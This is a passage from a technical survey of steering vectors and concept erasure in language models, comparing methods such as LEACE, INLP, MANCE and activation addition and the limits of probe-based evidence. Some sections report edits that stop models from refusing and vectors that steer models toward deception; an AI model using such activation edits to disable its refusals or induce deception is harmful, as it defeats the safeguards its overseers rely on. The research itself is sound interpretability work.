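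Under these assumptions, w must have a positive dot product with the difference in means, δ. If it did not, the reader's average score for feminine nouns would be no higher than its average for masculine ones. Giving every noun its class's average score would not raise the loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both averages with the overall average would not raise it either, since neither class would move away from its correct label. Every noun would then have the same score, so the original reader was no better than a constant guess. Conversely, any w with a positive dot product with δ beats a constant guess once we rescale it and add a suitable constant.

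Adding δ therefore moves every such reader's score the right way, while adding a vector in any other direction moves some reader's score the wrong way. In the two-dimensional example from the last section, the difference in means points along (1, 0) and the best probe along (1, −0.8). A poor reader with weights (1, 2) still sorts 64% of the nouns correctly. Pushing along the best probe's direction changes this reader's score by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which is the wrong way, while pushing along (1, 0) changes it by +1.

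This is what EleutherAI means by calling the difference in means worst-case optimal. The guarantee covers only the sign of the push, not its size, because a reader can satisfy the assumptions while giving δ hardly any weight. It also applies only if the model reads the concept linearly. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier findings that some concepts are "anti-steerable", meaning that their steering vector produces the opposite effect. If such a vector was a difference in means, at least one assumption must have failed. The model may not read the concept linearly, or the test inputs may have differed from the data used to compute the vector.

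Linear erasure depends on the same direction, since an edit linearly guards a concept exactly when it sends δ to zero. So within one layer, and for linear readouts, theory gives no reason for adding and removal to work along different directions. But removal is much more sensitive to errors in the direction.

Suppose our direction u is off from δ by an angle θ. Adding u still moves the activation by cos θ along δ for each unit of strength, whereas projecting out u leaves a gap between the class means that is sin θ times its original size. With an error of 20°, steering keeps 94% of its effect along δ, and we can make up the rest by increasing the strength. Projection leaves 34% of the gap. If the class means were originally four standard deviations apart, with independent noise of equal size in every direction, a new probe's accuracy would fall from 98% to only 75%. For small errors, the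 loss in steering grows with the square of the angle, while the gap that projection leaves grows in proportion to the angle.

### When steering is erasure

One paper may call a method steering while another calls it erasure. In *MidSteer*, steering in "erasure mode" subtracts each activation's component along the steering vector. This is a projection rather than the addition of a fixed vector, so it matches LEACE when whitening has no effect, as in the last section.

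The result links two ways of removing a component, and it does not imply that adding a fixed vector erases anything. It does, however, undermine the idea that only addition comes with an adjustable strength. *MidSteer* multiplies the projected component by a number β, giving

h − β(h·u)u

Setting β = 1 erases the component, and setting β = 2 reverses its sign. In the three-copy example, applying β = 3 to a alone sets a to −2 when the concept is present, which turns off the output at either threshold. Unlike adding −3, this changes nothing when the concept is absent.

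The edit erases the concept only at strength β = 1, though, because it multiplies the covariance with the label by 1 − β. At any other strength, a new probe could divide the component along u by 1 − β and recover the original activation exactly, so it would be just as accurate as a probe trained before the edit.

An experiment with SDXL, an image generator, shows how a reversal keeps the concept available. *MidSteer* applied an edit with a strength of 2 to turn horses into motorcycles and measured how well each image matched each word. For prompts about horses, the match with "horse" fell from 71.0 to 52.1 and the match with "motorcycle" rose from 49.1 to 69.5. For prompts about motorcycles, the opposite happened, and the match with "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 52.9. The edit had swapped the two concepts, so the difference between them remained. The method that *MidSteer* proposes changes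 only the horses, and it left the match with "motorcycle" at 70.7 for motorcycle prompts.

Adding a vector and erasing a concept differ mathematically in whether we can undo the edit. We can always undo an addition by subtracting the same vector, and a reversal by applying it again. But a true projection removes a component that we can't recover from the edited activation alone.

A good enough eraser can also be used for steering. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains an encoder that turns an activation into a version without the concept, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from this version and a concept label. If the decoder rebuilds the activation perfectly and the encoded version is statistically independent of the concept, the encoded version keeps as much information about the activation as any version independent of the concept can. Under these conditions,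 giving the decoder the other label changes only the concept.

The second result holds only if the remaining information is independent of the concept and has no symmetries. To see why symmetry matters, suppose that nouns vary only in gender and number, and that singular and plural are equally common in both genders. The encoder could write singular as 0 and plural as 1 for masculine nouns, and do the reverse for feminine ones. Its output would be independent of gender, and the decoder could rebuild every noun, but switching the gender label would also switch the noun's number. Independence is hard to achieve for grammatical gender in any case, because the identity of a French noun usually determines its gender.

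Under these conditions, perfect erasure also gives us exact steering. The reverse does not hold, because a vector can reliably change the article without separating gender from anything else.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that successful steering does not establish which direction to remove. Adding a small multiple αv of a steering vector v to an activation changes the model's output scores by approximately αJv, where the matrix J contains how strongly each score responds to each number in the activation. If a nonzero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves αJv unchanged, so infinitely many different vectors have equivalent effects on the output.

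Two vectors can steer equally well but differ greatly as directions to remove. Let v be the difference in means and v₀ a perpendicular vector of the same length that does not affect the output. Adding v + v₀ steers exactly as well as adding v, but the sum points 45° away from v, and projecting it out leaves 71% of the gap between the class means.

The proof needs such a v₀ to exist, which is not certain. A language model has tens of thousands of output scores but only a few thousand numbers in an activation, so every direction may have some small effect on the scores, and a direction that has no effect for one prompt may have one for another. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that activations vary mostly in a few dimensions, 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in a Llama model and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in a Qwen model. But the remaining directions may still affect later layers, and they acknowledge that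 they have not shown these to be the directions with no effect.

They also tested the idea on five traits, including formality and sentiment. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector changed how strongly the text showed the trait by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 they treated as negligible. When they made the perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector, it moved the output scores 54% to 105% as far as the steering vector had. Such vectors do affect what the model writes, but they have little effect on the trait being measured.

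In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the difference in means with the direction along which activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were 123° apart, yet texts steered with them differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This may mean that many directions control sentiment. But the test compared the steered texts only with each other, so it may also mean that neither vector changed sentiment much.

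The experiments support a weaker claim than the theorem. Vectors that differ substantially can have much the same effect on a chosen trait, even if their effects on the whole output differ. Even this weaker claim means that successful steering is a poor guide to what we should remove.

### Where zero is

Projection sets the amount of a concept along u to zero, but zero need not mean that the concept is absent. Suppose feminine nouns lie at 7 along the gender direction and masculine nouns at 3, and the model writes *la* for anything above 5. Projection moves both to 0. A linear probe can no longer tell them apart along this direction, but the model will treat every noun as more masculine than any noun was before projection.

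Projection here gives all the nouns the same value along u and moves their average from 5 to 0. The second change is the same as steering with −5u. So when projection changes a model's behaviour, or breaks the model, we cannot tell from that alone whether the missing information or the shift is the cause.

Marshall and colleagues separate the two with an affine edit, meaning one that includes a constant term. Write r⁻ for the mean activation without the behaviour, r for the difference in means and u for the direction of r. Their edit replaces h with

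h − (h·u)u + (r⁻·u)u + αr

The first two terms are projection. The third puts back the amount typical when the behaviour is absent, and the fourth adds a chosen amount. In the example, every noun ends up at 3 when α = 0 and at 7 when α = 1, wherever it started. Ordinary addition moves every noun by the same amount from its starting point, so it can be too weak for one input and too strong for another.

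They tested the edit on refusal in ten models. In Llama 3 8B, the affine edit made refusal depend less on the prompt and more on α than addition did, although the best values of α were −0.5 and 1.5 instead of 0 and 1. The contrast with projection was clearest in RWKV v5, a recurrent network. Projecting out the refusal direction made it produce strings of numbers and word fragments, while the affine edit with α = 0 stopped it from refusing and kept its text coherent. Since both edits remove the same component, the choice of zero point must have caused the breakdown. Preliminary attempts with LEACE, a more careful erasure method, brought no further improvement and often made control worse.

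An affine edit can erase and steer at the same time. For any α, it gives every activation the same component along u, which removes the gap between the class means, while α still controls the output. Refusal has a natural reference point, the average activation when the model complies, but French gender has none because every noun is either masculine or feminine. Using the masculine average would favour *le* for every noun. If we used the overall average, 5, every noun would sit on the boundary, and any remaining gender information would determine the article.

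## Whether a concept can still be read after erasure

Researchers train new probes on the edited activations to find out how much of a concept remains after an edit. Linear probes fail after linear erasure, as the theory predicts. Nonlinear probes often still succeed, sometimes with very little loss of accuracy. Newer methods reduce the accuracy of nonlinear probes to nearly chance, but this result depends on which probes the researchers tried.

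### Word vectors that still cluster by gender

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested two earlier methods for removing gender bias from word vectors. One projects out a gender direction computed from ten word pairs such as *he* and *she*. The other trains new vectors that concentrate gender information in a single coordinate, which users then drop. Earlier evaluations of both methods measured success by how much closer a word's vector remained to one of *he* and *she* than to the other.

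Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that leaned most towards each gender before debiasing, leaving out words such as *mother* that are gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm then sorted the debiased vectors into two groups without using labels. The groups matched gender for 92.5% of the words after the projection and 85.6% with the retrained vectors, compared with almost 100% for ordinary vectors. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy after the projection and 96.5% with the retrained vectors. Debiasing had moved *nurse* away from explicitly feminine words but left it close to *receptionist* and *caregiver*.

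Neither method equalises the class means, so this does not show that linear erasure fails. A direction computed from a few word pairs is also a poor choice. When Ravfogel and colleagues projected out ten such hand-picked directions, a linear classifier still reached 80.7% accuracy, whereas ten rounds of INLP reduced that to 54.4%.

After 35 rounds of INLP, the two clusters no longer matched gender. A linear probe's accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the nonlinear test after a single mean projection, accuracy was 81.6%, so the extra rounds of INLP gave no added protection against this kind of probe.

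Some of the gender information that remains after erasure may be part of a word's ordinary meaning. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that *chemist* may still count as masculine when judged by its neighbours because it lies near other scientific words, many of which leaned masculine before the edit. An edit that separated *chemist* from those words would damage the vectors.

### What a refitted classifier recovers

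In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, each labelled with a gender and a profession. They then measured how well a linear classifier could predict the profession, and whether it did equally well for women and men. For each profession, they calculated the true-positive-rate gap, which is the difference between the share of women and the share of men in that profession whom the classifier identifies correctly. They combined these gaps as a root mean square.

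| | Profession accuracy | Gap between genders |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the profession classifier on the edited activations undid about two-thirds of the improvement. Belrose and colleagues don't explain why. The 0.084 figure seems to come from a classifier trained before the edit, with weights fitted to the original activations. Refitting can produce new weights that use whatever differences the edit left behind.

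Those differences can exist even though LEACE's guarantee holds. The gap compares women and men within each profession, but LEACE guarantees equal averages only over the whole dataset, so the averages among nurses, for example, can still differ. A classifier that picks among 28 professions can also leak a linearly guarded concept, as the section on linear erasure explains.

Other results on similar data fit the profession-based explanation. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round of INLP on people from a single profession, and the gap for BERT fell from 0.184 to 0.095. Their procedure includes retraining the final classifier. Haghighatkhah and colleagues used one mean projection per profession and also cut the gap by about half. But both edits removed many more dimensions than LEACE did, and profession accuracy fell to about 75%, so the comparison is only suggestive.

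The rise to 0.158 matters for any claim that is based on a fixed classifier. A small gap may fairly describe how that classifier behaves if nobody retrains it, but it is weak evidence about what a new classifier could learn from the same activations.

### Why erasing with one kernel fails against another

Kernels are a natural way to extend linear erasure. Kernel methods in effect compute extra features from each activation, such as squares and products of its numbers, and then apply a linear method to those features. Researchers have built kernel versions of R-LACE and of SAL, a similar linear eraser. According to Belrose and colleagues, an eraser fitted with one kernel does not protect well against probes that use a different one.

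As an invented example, suppose that the value x along some direction is −1 or +1 equally often for masculine nouns. For feminine nouns, x is 0 half the time and −√2 or +√2 a quarter of the time each. Both genders have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, so an eraser that uses only the features x and x² removes nothing. But a probe that also has x⁴ can compute x⁴ − 2x², which is −1 for every masculine noun and 0 for every feminine one.

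*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* adds that linearly erasing a concept from a kernel's features stops only linear probes on those features. In the example, x² is always 1 for masculine nouns and either 0 or 2 for feminine ones, so a nonlinear probe can tell them apart using x² alone.

Obliviator, the method introduced in that paper, instead trains a small encoder network to produce a new vector such that no features computed from it can be linked to the concept. It measures this link with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). A similar measure limited to linear functions would add up the squared covariances between activation and label, which LEACE already sets to zero. HSIC extends this sum to a very large family of smooth functions. With a suitable kernel, its true value is zero only if the vector and the concept are statistically independent,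 but in practice we can only estimate that value from a sample.

Obliviator works in rounds because erasing the concept conflicts with keeping other information, and trying to do both in one step tends to give poor results. In each round, training lowers the HSIC between the encoder's output and the concept, while keeping the output's HSIC high with the original activation, the round's input and, if available, the labels of another task. A second step searches for functions of the encoder's output that correlate with the information to be kept but not with the concept. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

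The final vector may have a different number of dimensions from the original activation. As *MANCE* points out, this doesn't matter for a probe, but we can't simply put the vector back into the network. Steering doesn't have this problem, because adding a vector to an activation doesn't change its number of dimensions.

### Keeping edits close to natural activations

*MANCE* keeps the original dimensions. It trains a nonlinear probe and uses the probe's gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in an activation on the prediction. Following the gradient alone could produce activations unlike any the model normally computes and damage other information. So MANCE finds the nearest unedited activations and the main directions in which they vary. It restricts the edit to those directions and limits each step to a tenth of the average distance to these neighbours. It does this for 60 rounds,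 retraining the probe every eight.

The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the two directions in which the classes' spreads differ most. The tests covered 119 settings. In 39 of them, the concept was gender, safety or sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), each tested in 13 language models. The other 80 involved facial attributes in images. To make the comparison fair, each method was allowed to lose only a limited amount of accuracy on other labels, such as profession when gender was being erased.

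For the language models, the table gives leakage in percentage points above a baseline of always guessing the most common label. The counts show how often a method came within half a point of that baseline, out of the settings where it stayed within the limit.

| Method | Leakage, 1-point limit | Near guessing | Leakage, 5-point limit | Near guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
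| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

*MANCE* is inconsistent about Obliviator, since another of its summaries counts only 13 settings as within the limit, all of them at chance. Its results for individual concepts are more informative than the averages and show that some concepts are harder to erase than others. LEACE and the removal of the two extra directions brought the nonlinear probe down to guessing for sycophancy, but left it 14.8 points above guessing for gender and 11.5 for safety. The later rounds reduced these gaps to 1.0 and 0.2 points.

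The result also depends on which other labels we want to keep. MANCE++ could stay within the 1-point limit for 39 of the 40 facial attributes when those labels were the ones least correlated with the target, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated, as lipstick is with being male.

There are two reasons to treat the scores near zero with caution. The final test used one kind of probe, a retrained two-layer network with 128 hidden units. This was weaker than the probe MANCE had been trained to defeat, which had 512 hidden units and trained for longer. The researchers also appear to have chosen the best round for each method using the same test data on which they report leakage. With 2,400 test examples, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about one point, so picking the round closest to chance will tend to understate the leakage.

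### One model for erasure and steering

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses a simpler objective than Obliviator to train the encoder and decoder described in the last section. The encoder outputs a code of 512 numbers. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the HSIC between the code and the concept. The decoder receives the label separately, so the code does not need to contain the concept, and the penalty trains the encoder to leave it out.

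Let X be the activation, C the concept and Z the code. If Z is independent of C, then

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

Here I(X; Z) is the amount of information the code carries about the activation, and H(X | Z, C) is the uncertainty about the activation that remains once the code and the label are known. H(X | C) depends only on the data, so the code can keep more information only if H(X | Z, C) shrinks. The decoder is trained to rebuild the activation in order to shrink this term. With perfect reconstruction, H(X | Z, C) is zero and the code keeps the maximum, H(X | C).

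Erasure uses only the code, while steering decodes it with a different label. The theory assumes that no two combinations of concept and other content produce the same activation. It also assumes, as discussed in the last section, that the other content is independent of the concept and, for exact steering, has no symmetries. Training is not guaranteed to achieve perfect reconstruction or independence.

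After the new method erased gender from BERT's activations for biographies, a probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell from over 99% to about 56%, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from about 80.5% to 74%. At a similar level of gender leakage, profession accuracy after erasure with Obliviator was only 56%, or 61% when the profession labels were used during erasure. The new method also preserved more profession accuracy than Obliviator on three other language models, although a probe could still predict gender with about 63% accuracy on one of them.

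The main adversary was a network with five hidden layers. The researchers trained it three times on each set of codes and reported the highest accuracy. They also tried a network with four layers, a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel and a nearest-neighbour classifier. These three reached between 54.3% and 56.8% accuracy on the biographies. Neither this paper nor *MANCE* compares the two methods, so we can't tell from these papers which erases better.

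A more direct test found that some of the concept remained. On two sets of tweets labelled by dialect, the researchers estimated the HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, between code and concept and compared it with the values from shuffled labels. The test never detected dependence in samples of 1,000 tweets. In samples of 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 for one dataset and 10 of 20 for the other. If code and concept were independent, it would do so in about one in 20. The remaining dependence is therefore weak but real.

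Putting the erased activations back into a language model was much harder than erasing the concept. The decoder needs a label to produce an activation, but if it always gets the same label, the activation carries no more of the original concept than the code does. The researchers tried this with toxicity in Qwen2.5-7B, replacing final-layer activations with versions decoded as non-toxic. New probes predicted the toxicity of the prompt with 77.1% accuracy, down from 86.8%. But the generated text became unusable, and its perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Rebuilding the activations without changing the label did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error. A code four times as large gave a perplexity of 10.9.

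The better solution was to go back to addition. This method took the difference between the activation decoded as non-toxic and the one decoded as toxic, and added it to the original activation. Average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074, while perplexity rose only to 3.81. Because this method keeps the original activation, the guarantee about erasure no longer applies. The same model could steer fluently without solving the harder problem of replacing the activation.

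In a simulation, researchers made one of three hidden factors depend more and more strongly on the concept. Probes still could not read the concept from the code, but the code gradually lost information about that factor. A classifier assigned every steered activation to the new class throughout, so its perfect score did not reflect the rise in squared distance from the correct activation, from 0.011 to 0.206. For toxicity, the trade-off between erasing the concept and keeping other information is unavoidable. A prompt's topic alone predicts whether it is toxic with 71.4% accuracy, so erasing toxicity any further would also remove information about the topic.

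### What a probe's score can show

If a new probe predicts a concept on examples it has not seen, the concept is readable from the activations. If the probe fails, a different probe may still be able to read it. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word vectors, a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel predicted gender no better than chance, but a small neural network predicted it from the same vectors with 85.0% accuracy. Had they tried only the support vector machine, they might have concluded that INLP had also erased the gender information available to nonlinear classifiers. They also cite earlier work in which a concept seemed protected from one classifier, but another classifier of the same design could often extract it.

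In the toxicity experiment in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, one steering method uses an invertible map to match the means and covariances of the two classes. New probes read toxicity from the steered activations with 71.3% accuracy. Applying the inverse map raised probe accuracy to 84.9%. An invertible map cannot destroy information, so the lower score meant only that the concept was harder for those probes to find.

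A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the concept, as the earlier example of phrase boundaries in BERT illustrates. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which layer we should edit. Belrose and colleagues found that erasing part of speech from a single layer of BERT did the most damage at layer 11, whereas linear probes read part of speech best from earlier layers.

Steering can change what a model does while making the original concept easier to read. In a test on Llama-2-7B, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* used activation addition to push the model towards words of the opposite gender after each biography. In 92.6% of cases, the model then gave more probability to words of the new gender. New probes could recover the original gender from the steered activations with 99.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% before steering. The direction of the push presumably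 depended on the original gender, so the edit added information about it. Adding the same vector to every activation could not have caused that increase.

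## How reliably steering works and what its success shows

Steering usually moves a model's outputs in the intended direction on average, but the effect varies widely between inputs. For some behaviours, it moves the output the wrong way on about as many inputs as the right way. Strong steering also damages the text, so a method can look excellent or poor depending on whether the score counts that damage. Even an edit that works almost perfectly is weak evidence about where a network stores a concept, because equally good edits can be found at randomly chosen places.

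### Vectors from contrasting prompts

Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it generated text. Later that year, Panickssery and colleagues averaged the difference over many pairs of prompts and called the method contrastive activation addition.

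In one such pair, from a dataset about impatience, both prompts contain the question of whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, but one ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. The method records the activation at that letter, subtracts the patient version from the impatient one, and averages the differences over all pairs to get a difference in means.

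### Inputs that move the wrong way

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this method on 36 datasets with Llama 2-7B-Chat. Braun built each vector from 250 pairs, added it at one layer, and measured how far it shifted the model's preference towards the target answer on 500 new questions. The preference rose on average but fell on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. These figures include falls too small to change the model's answer, so steering switched the model away from the target answer on fewer than a third of the questions.

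Better training prompts did not make steering reliable. Braun compared seven ways of building the prompt pairs, some of which added instructions or worked examples. Some of the resulting vectors were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Yet none was clearly better than the others, and they mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets. Their successes and failures overlapped much less on individual questions. The behaviour being steered therefore seems to determine how well steering works on average, while the choice of vector affects which inputs it fails on.

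Steering worked better when the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes of activations overlapped little along the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. Braun also cites 2024 experiments by Tan and colleagues in which the models' preference for particular answer tokens, such as A over B, explained part of the unreliability, even though the training data were balanced.

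In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to explain why the same steering vector works on one input and fails on another. For each input, they define an axis from the model's current state to a fluent output expressing the concept. A vector averaged over many inputs will deviate from this axis, and the deviation may push the model further towards the concept or towards competing concepts. Once we know the axis, we can calculate the size of the deviation, but we cannot tell which directions help, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis.

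Gao and colleagues report the expected pattern across 100 concepts and several steering methods. If they are right, we can predict the general trend but not the outcome for a particular input. Finding the axis also requires an example of the desired output, which we usually don't have before steering.

### How the scoring changes the result

*AxBench* (2025) compared ways of making two Gemma-2 models express 500 concepts. It gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent, and combined them with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any one made the overall score zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, while adding the difference in means scored 0.239 and using directions from a sparse autoencoder scored 0.165. Prompting beat every method that edits activations. Stronger steering made the models follow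 instructions less well, which the harmonic mean penalises heavily.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) built steering vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100, with separate scores for the target behaviour and the quality of the text. The table compares steering with prompting the same model.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
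|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting on traits and misaligned behaviour, but coherence averaged only 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. Relevance to the question also fell from around 80 to 44.0. These averages seem to include steering strengths well above the best one, so a carefully tuned vector might do less damage. As the strength increased, the target behaviour became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a general disposition but cannot supply the facts needed to imitate Marie Curie. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it directly.

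Bas and Novak also found no relation between how far apart the two sets of examples were and how well steering worked (a correlation of −0.045). This doesn't necessarily contradict Braun, because the two studies measured different things. Braun measured the distance between the sets relative to the spread within them, and the change that steering caused. Bas and Novak used the raw distance and the final trait score, which also depends on how strongly the model shows the trait without steering.

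In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) report almost complete success on a third benchmark. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and areas of expertise, and showed that a vector can fail because it comes from the wrong token. For fears, vectors from the marker just before the word "assistant" in the chat format succeeded 74.5% of the time, compared with 10.3% for vectors from the marker just after it. For moods, the later marker was better, at 99.0% against 72.5%.

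One steering method chooses a token at each layer by how much attention it pays to the part of the prompt that introduces the concept. This raised average success from 49.3% to 78.2%. Also weighting the training examples by this attention raised it to 94.8%. Hundreds of concepts had therefore seemed impossible to steer only because their vectors were poor. As with erasure, a failure may come from the chosen direction rather than the concept.

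However, the test was much more lenient than *AxBench*. The model answered five short questions per concept at several steering strengths, and another model judged only whether each answer expressed the concept, with no separate penalty for incoherent text. Davarmanesh and colleagues kept the best score for each question across all strengths, so success at one strength out of ten counted as much as success at all ten. The 94.8% result shows that a suitable strength nearly always exists, but not that we could choose it in advance.

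Steering does not always harm performance. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used vectors to make six models perform 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense. The steered models were less accurate than the unsteered ones in at most 1% of cases. But Nadaf reports accuracy at the best layer and strength for each task, so the rate may be higher for settings fixed beforehand. Steering can also affect behaviours that a test doesn't measure. *SteeringControl* (2025) tried five popular methods on two models and found that poor combinations of method, model and target behaviour could severely disrupt other behaviours.

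### Equally good edits at random places

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested whether a vector that works well at one place in a network and poorly elsewhere shows that the concept is stored there. The test used truthfulness as the concept and attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that move information between token positions, as the places.

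Wang and Veitch started from an earlier method, inference-time intervention, which trains a probe on the output of each attention head and adds steering vectors at the heads whose probes are most accurate. In Alpaca-7B, these were 16 of the 1,024 heads. They asked the model questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and scored its answers for truthfulness and informativeness. Steering at the selected heads worked much better than steering at 16 randomly chosen heads, which often had no noticeable effect. They repeated the random choice 16 times, and the difference was far too large to be chance.

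But the probes and the steering vectors came from the same activations. A head with a poor probe is likely to have a noisy steering vector too, so it may look unimportant only because the vector is bad. To compare places fairly, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each one.

They turned the search into a training problem. For each question, the training data paired a truthful answer with an untruthful one. Training made the truthful answer more likely relative to the untruthful one than it was in the original model, up to a set margin. If o is the list of all head outputs in a layer and W is the matrix that maps them into the residual stream, the edit adds

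(a·o)Wb

to the stream, where a and b are learned vectors. Here b acts as the steering vector, and a·o sets its strength for each input. To confine the edit to certain heads, they allowed b to be nonzero only there.

When all heads could be edited, this training produced answers that were almost as truthful and informative as possible, far better than those from the original steering method. Editing only the 16 selected heads worked about as well, and so did editing many sets of 16 random heads, including sets where the original method had failed. The selected heads had seemed important mostly because the original method used poor vectors at the other heads.

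Wang and Veitch then considered whether 16 heads gave the training too much freedom. They tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of them each matched the result for the whole model. None of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is typical, around 200 of the model's heads would work equally well. This is probably because every head writes to the residual stream, so a trained vector at one head can influence much of the later computation.

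This edit is more flexible than adding a fixed vector. The restriction applies to b but not to a, so an edit that writes at one head can still use the outputs of every head in that layer to set its strength. An edit at a random head may then depend on information about truthfulness from other heads. The argument for localization still fails, because a successful edit at a head wouldn't show that the information is in that head.

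The experiment covers one behaviour in one fairly small model. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage when the researchers measured the probabilities of fixed multiple-choice answers instead of the model's written text. But one counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit does not by itself prove that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. To claim that we could monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads, we would need evidence that those heads are necessary for it, because edits at unrelated heads can change the behaviour too.

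### Whether a working vector matches the concept

A steering vector could still represent the right concept even if it can be used in many places. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tested this with sparse autoencoders. These learn directions called features, which often come with labels describing when they are active. If a steering vector represents its intended concept, the feature with the matching label should be among the largest parts of the vector.

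Shukla tested 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT and found that steering vectors almost never aligned with the features matching their concepts. The matching feature was among the 20 most closely aligned with the vector in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance for any combination of method and layer. Where vectors did seem to align with features, those features mostly concerned formatting and syntax. The vectors that changed behaviour most came from gradient training and were nearly perpendicular to the matching features.

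This could mean that either the vectors or the features miss the concepts. An autoencoder may split one concept across many features, and a label may describe its feature badly. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found only a weak rank correlation, about 0.3, between the interpretability of 90 autoencoders trained on three models and their usefulness for steering. The recovery test therefore shows that the two methods disagree, but not which is closer to what the model uses.

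Evidence obtained without autoencoders also suggests that a vector can steer a model effectively without being the concept's own direction. *Causality ≠ Invariance* extracted vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions and found them nearly perpendicular. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found that vectors for five different traits were nearly perpendicular to one another but mostly changed the same general tendency to act independently. These results fit the earlier argument that many different vectors can have much the same effect.

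A vector may also work by starting a computation. Nadaf looked for the correct answer by applying the model's final stage to the activations of earlier layers. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the answer was hardly ever readable at any layer beforehand. A later version of *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports that a small nonlinear probe found the answer in five of ten such cases, but no decoder found it in the other five. Applying the final stage to the steering vectors gave incoherent lists of words, even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy. If a vector makes the model look up a capital city but doesn't contain the city's name, we have no reason to expect that projecting the vector out would erase the name.

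Sometimes steering appears to work for reasons that have little to do with the intended concept. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) took edits meant to correct faulty reasoning and also tested them on rules the model already handled well. Often the edit had only made the model favour one label. Such an edit looks like a repair if the model had been choosing the other label too often, but it causes new errors where the model was already right.

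The LessWrong post *finding features in transformers contrastive directions* compared difference-in-means vectors for gender, language and programming language with random directions and autoencoder features in three model families. The difference-in-means vectors produced a much stronger response, while the other directions needed far larger pushes. The models are therefore especially sensitive to the gender vector. Projecting that direction out would test whether they also depend on it.

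## What happens when a direction is removed and when it is added

Projecting a direction out of a language model can leave the text it generates almost unchanged or damage it badly, depending on which direction is removed, how many layers are edited and what kind of concept is targeted. Adding a direction more often has a visible effect, partly because experimenters can increase its strength until the output changes. The fairest comparisons come from the few experiments that apply both operations to the same direction in the same model.

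### The choice of direction

A small experiment on GPT-2 shows how much the result of erasing a concept can depend on which direction is removed. The researcher used a linear probe on the activations halfway through a 48-layer version of the model, and it distinguished sentences about men from sentences about women with 95% accuracy. After the researcher projected the probe's direction out of those activations, a new probe still reached 90%, and the model's text barely changed. Removing the direction found by R-LACE instead cut a new probe's accuracy to about 50%. It also changed the text much more, and the model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" fitted better.

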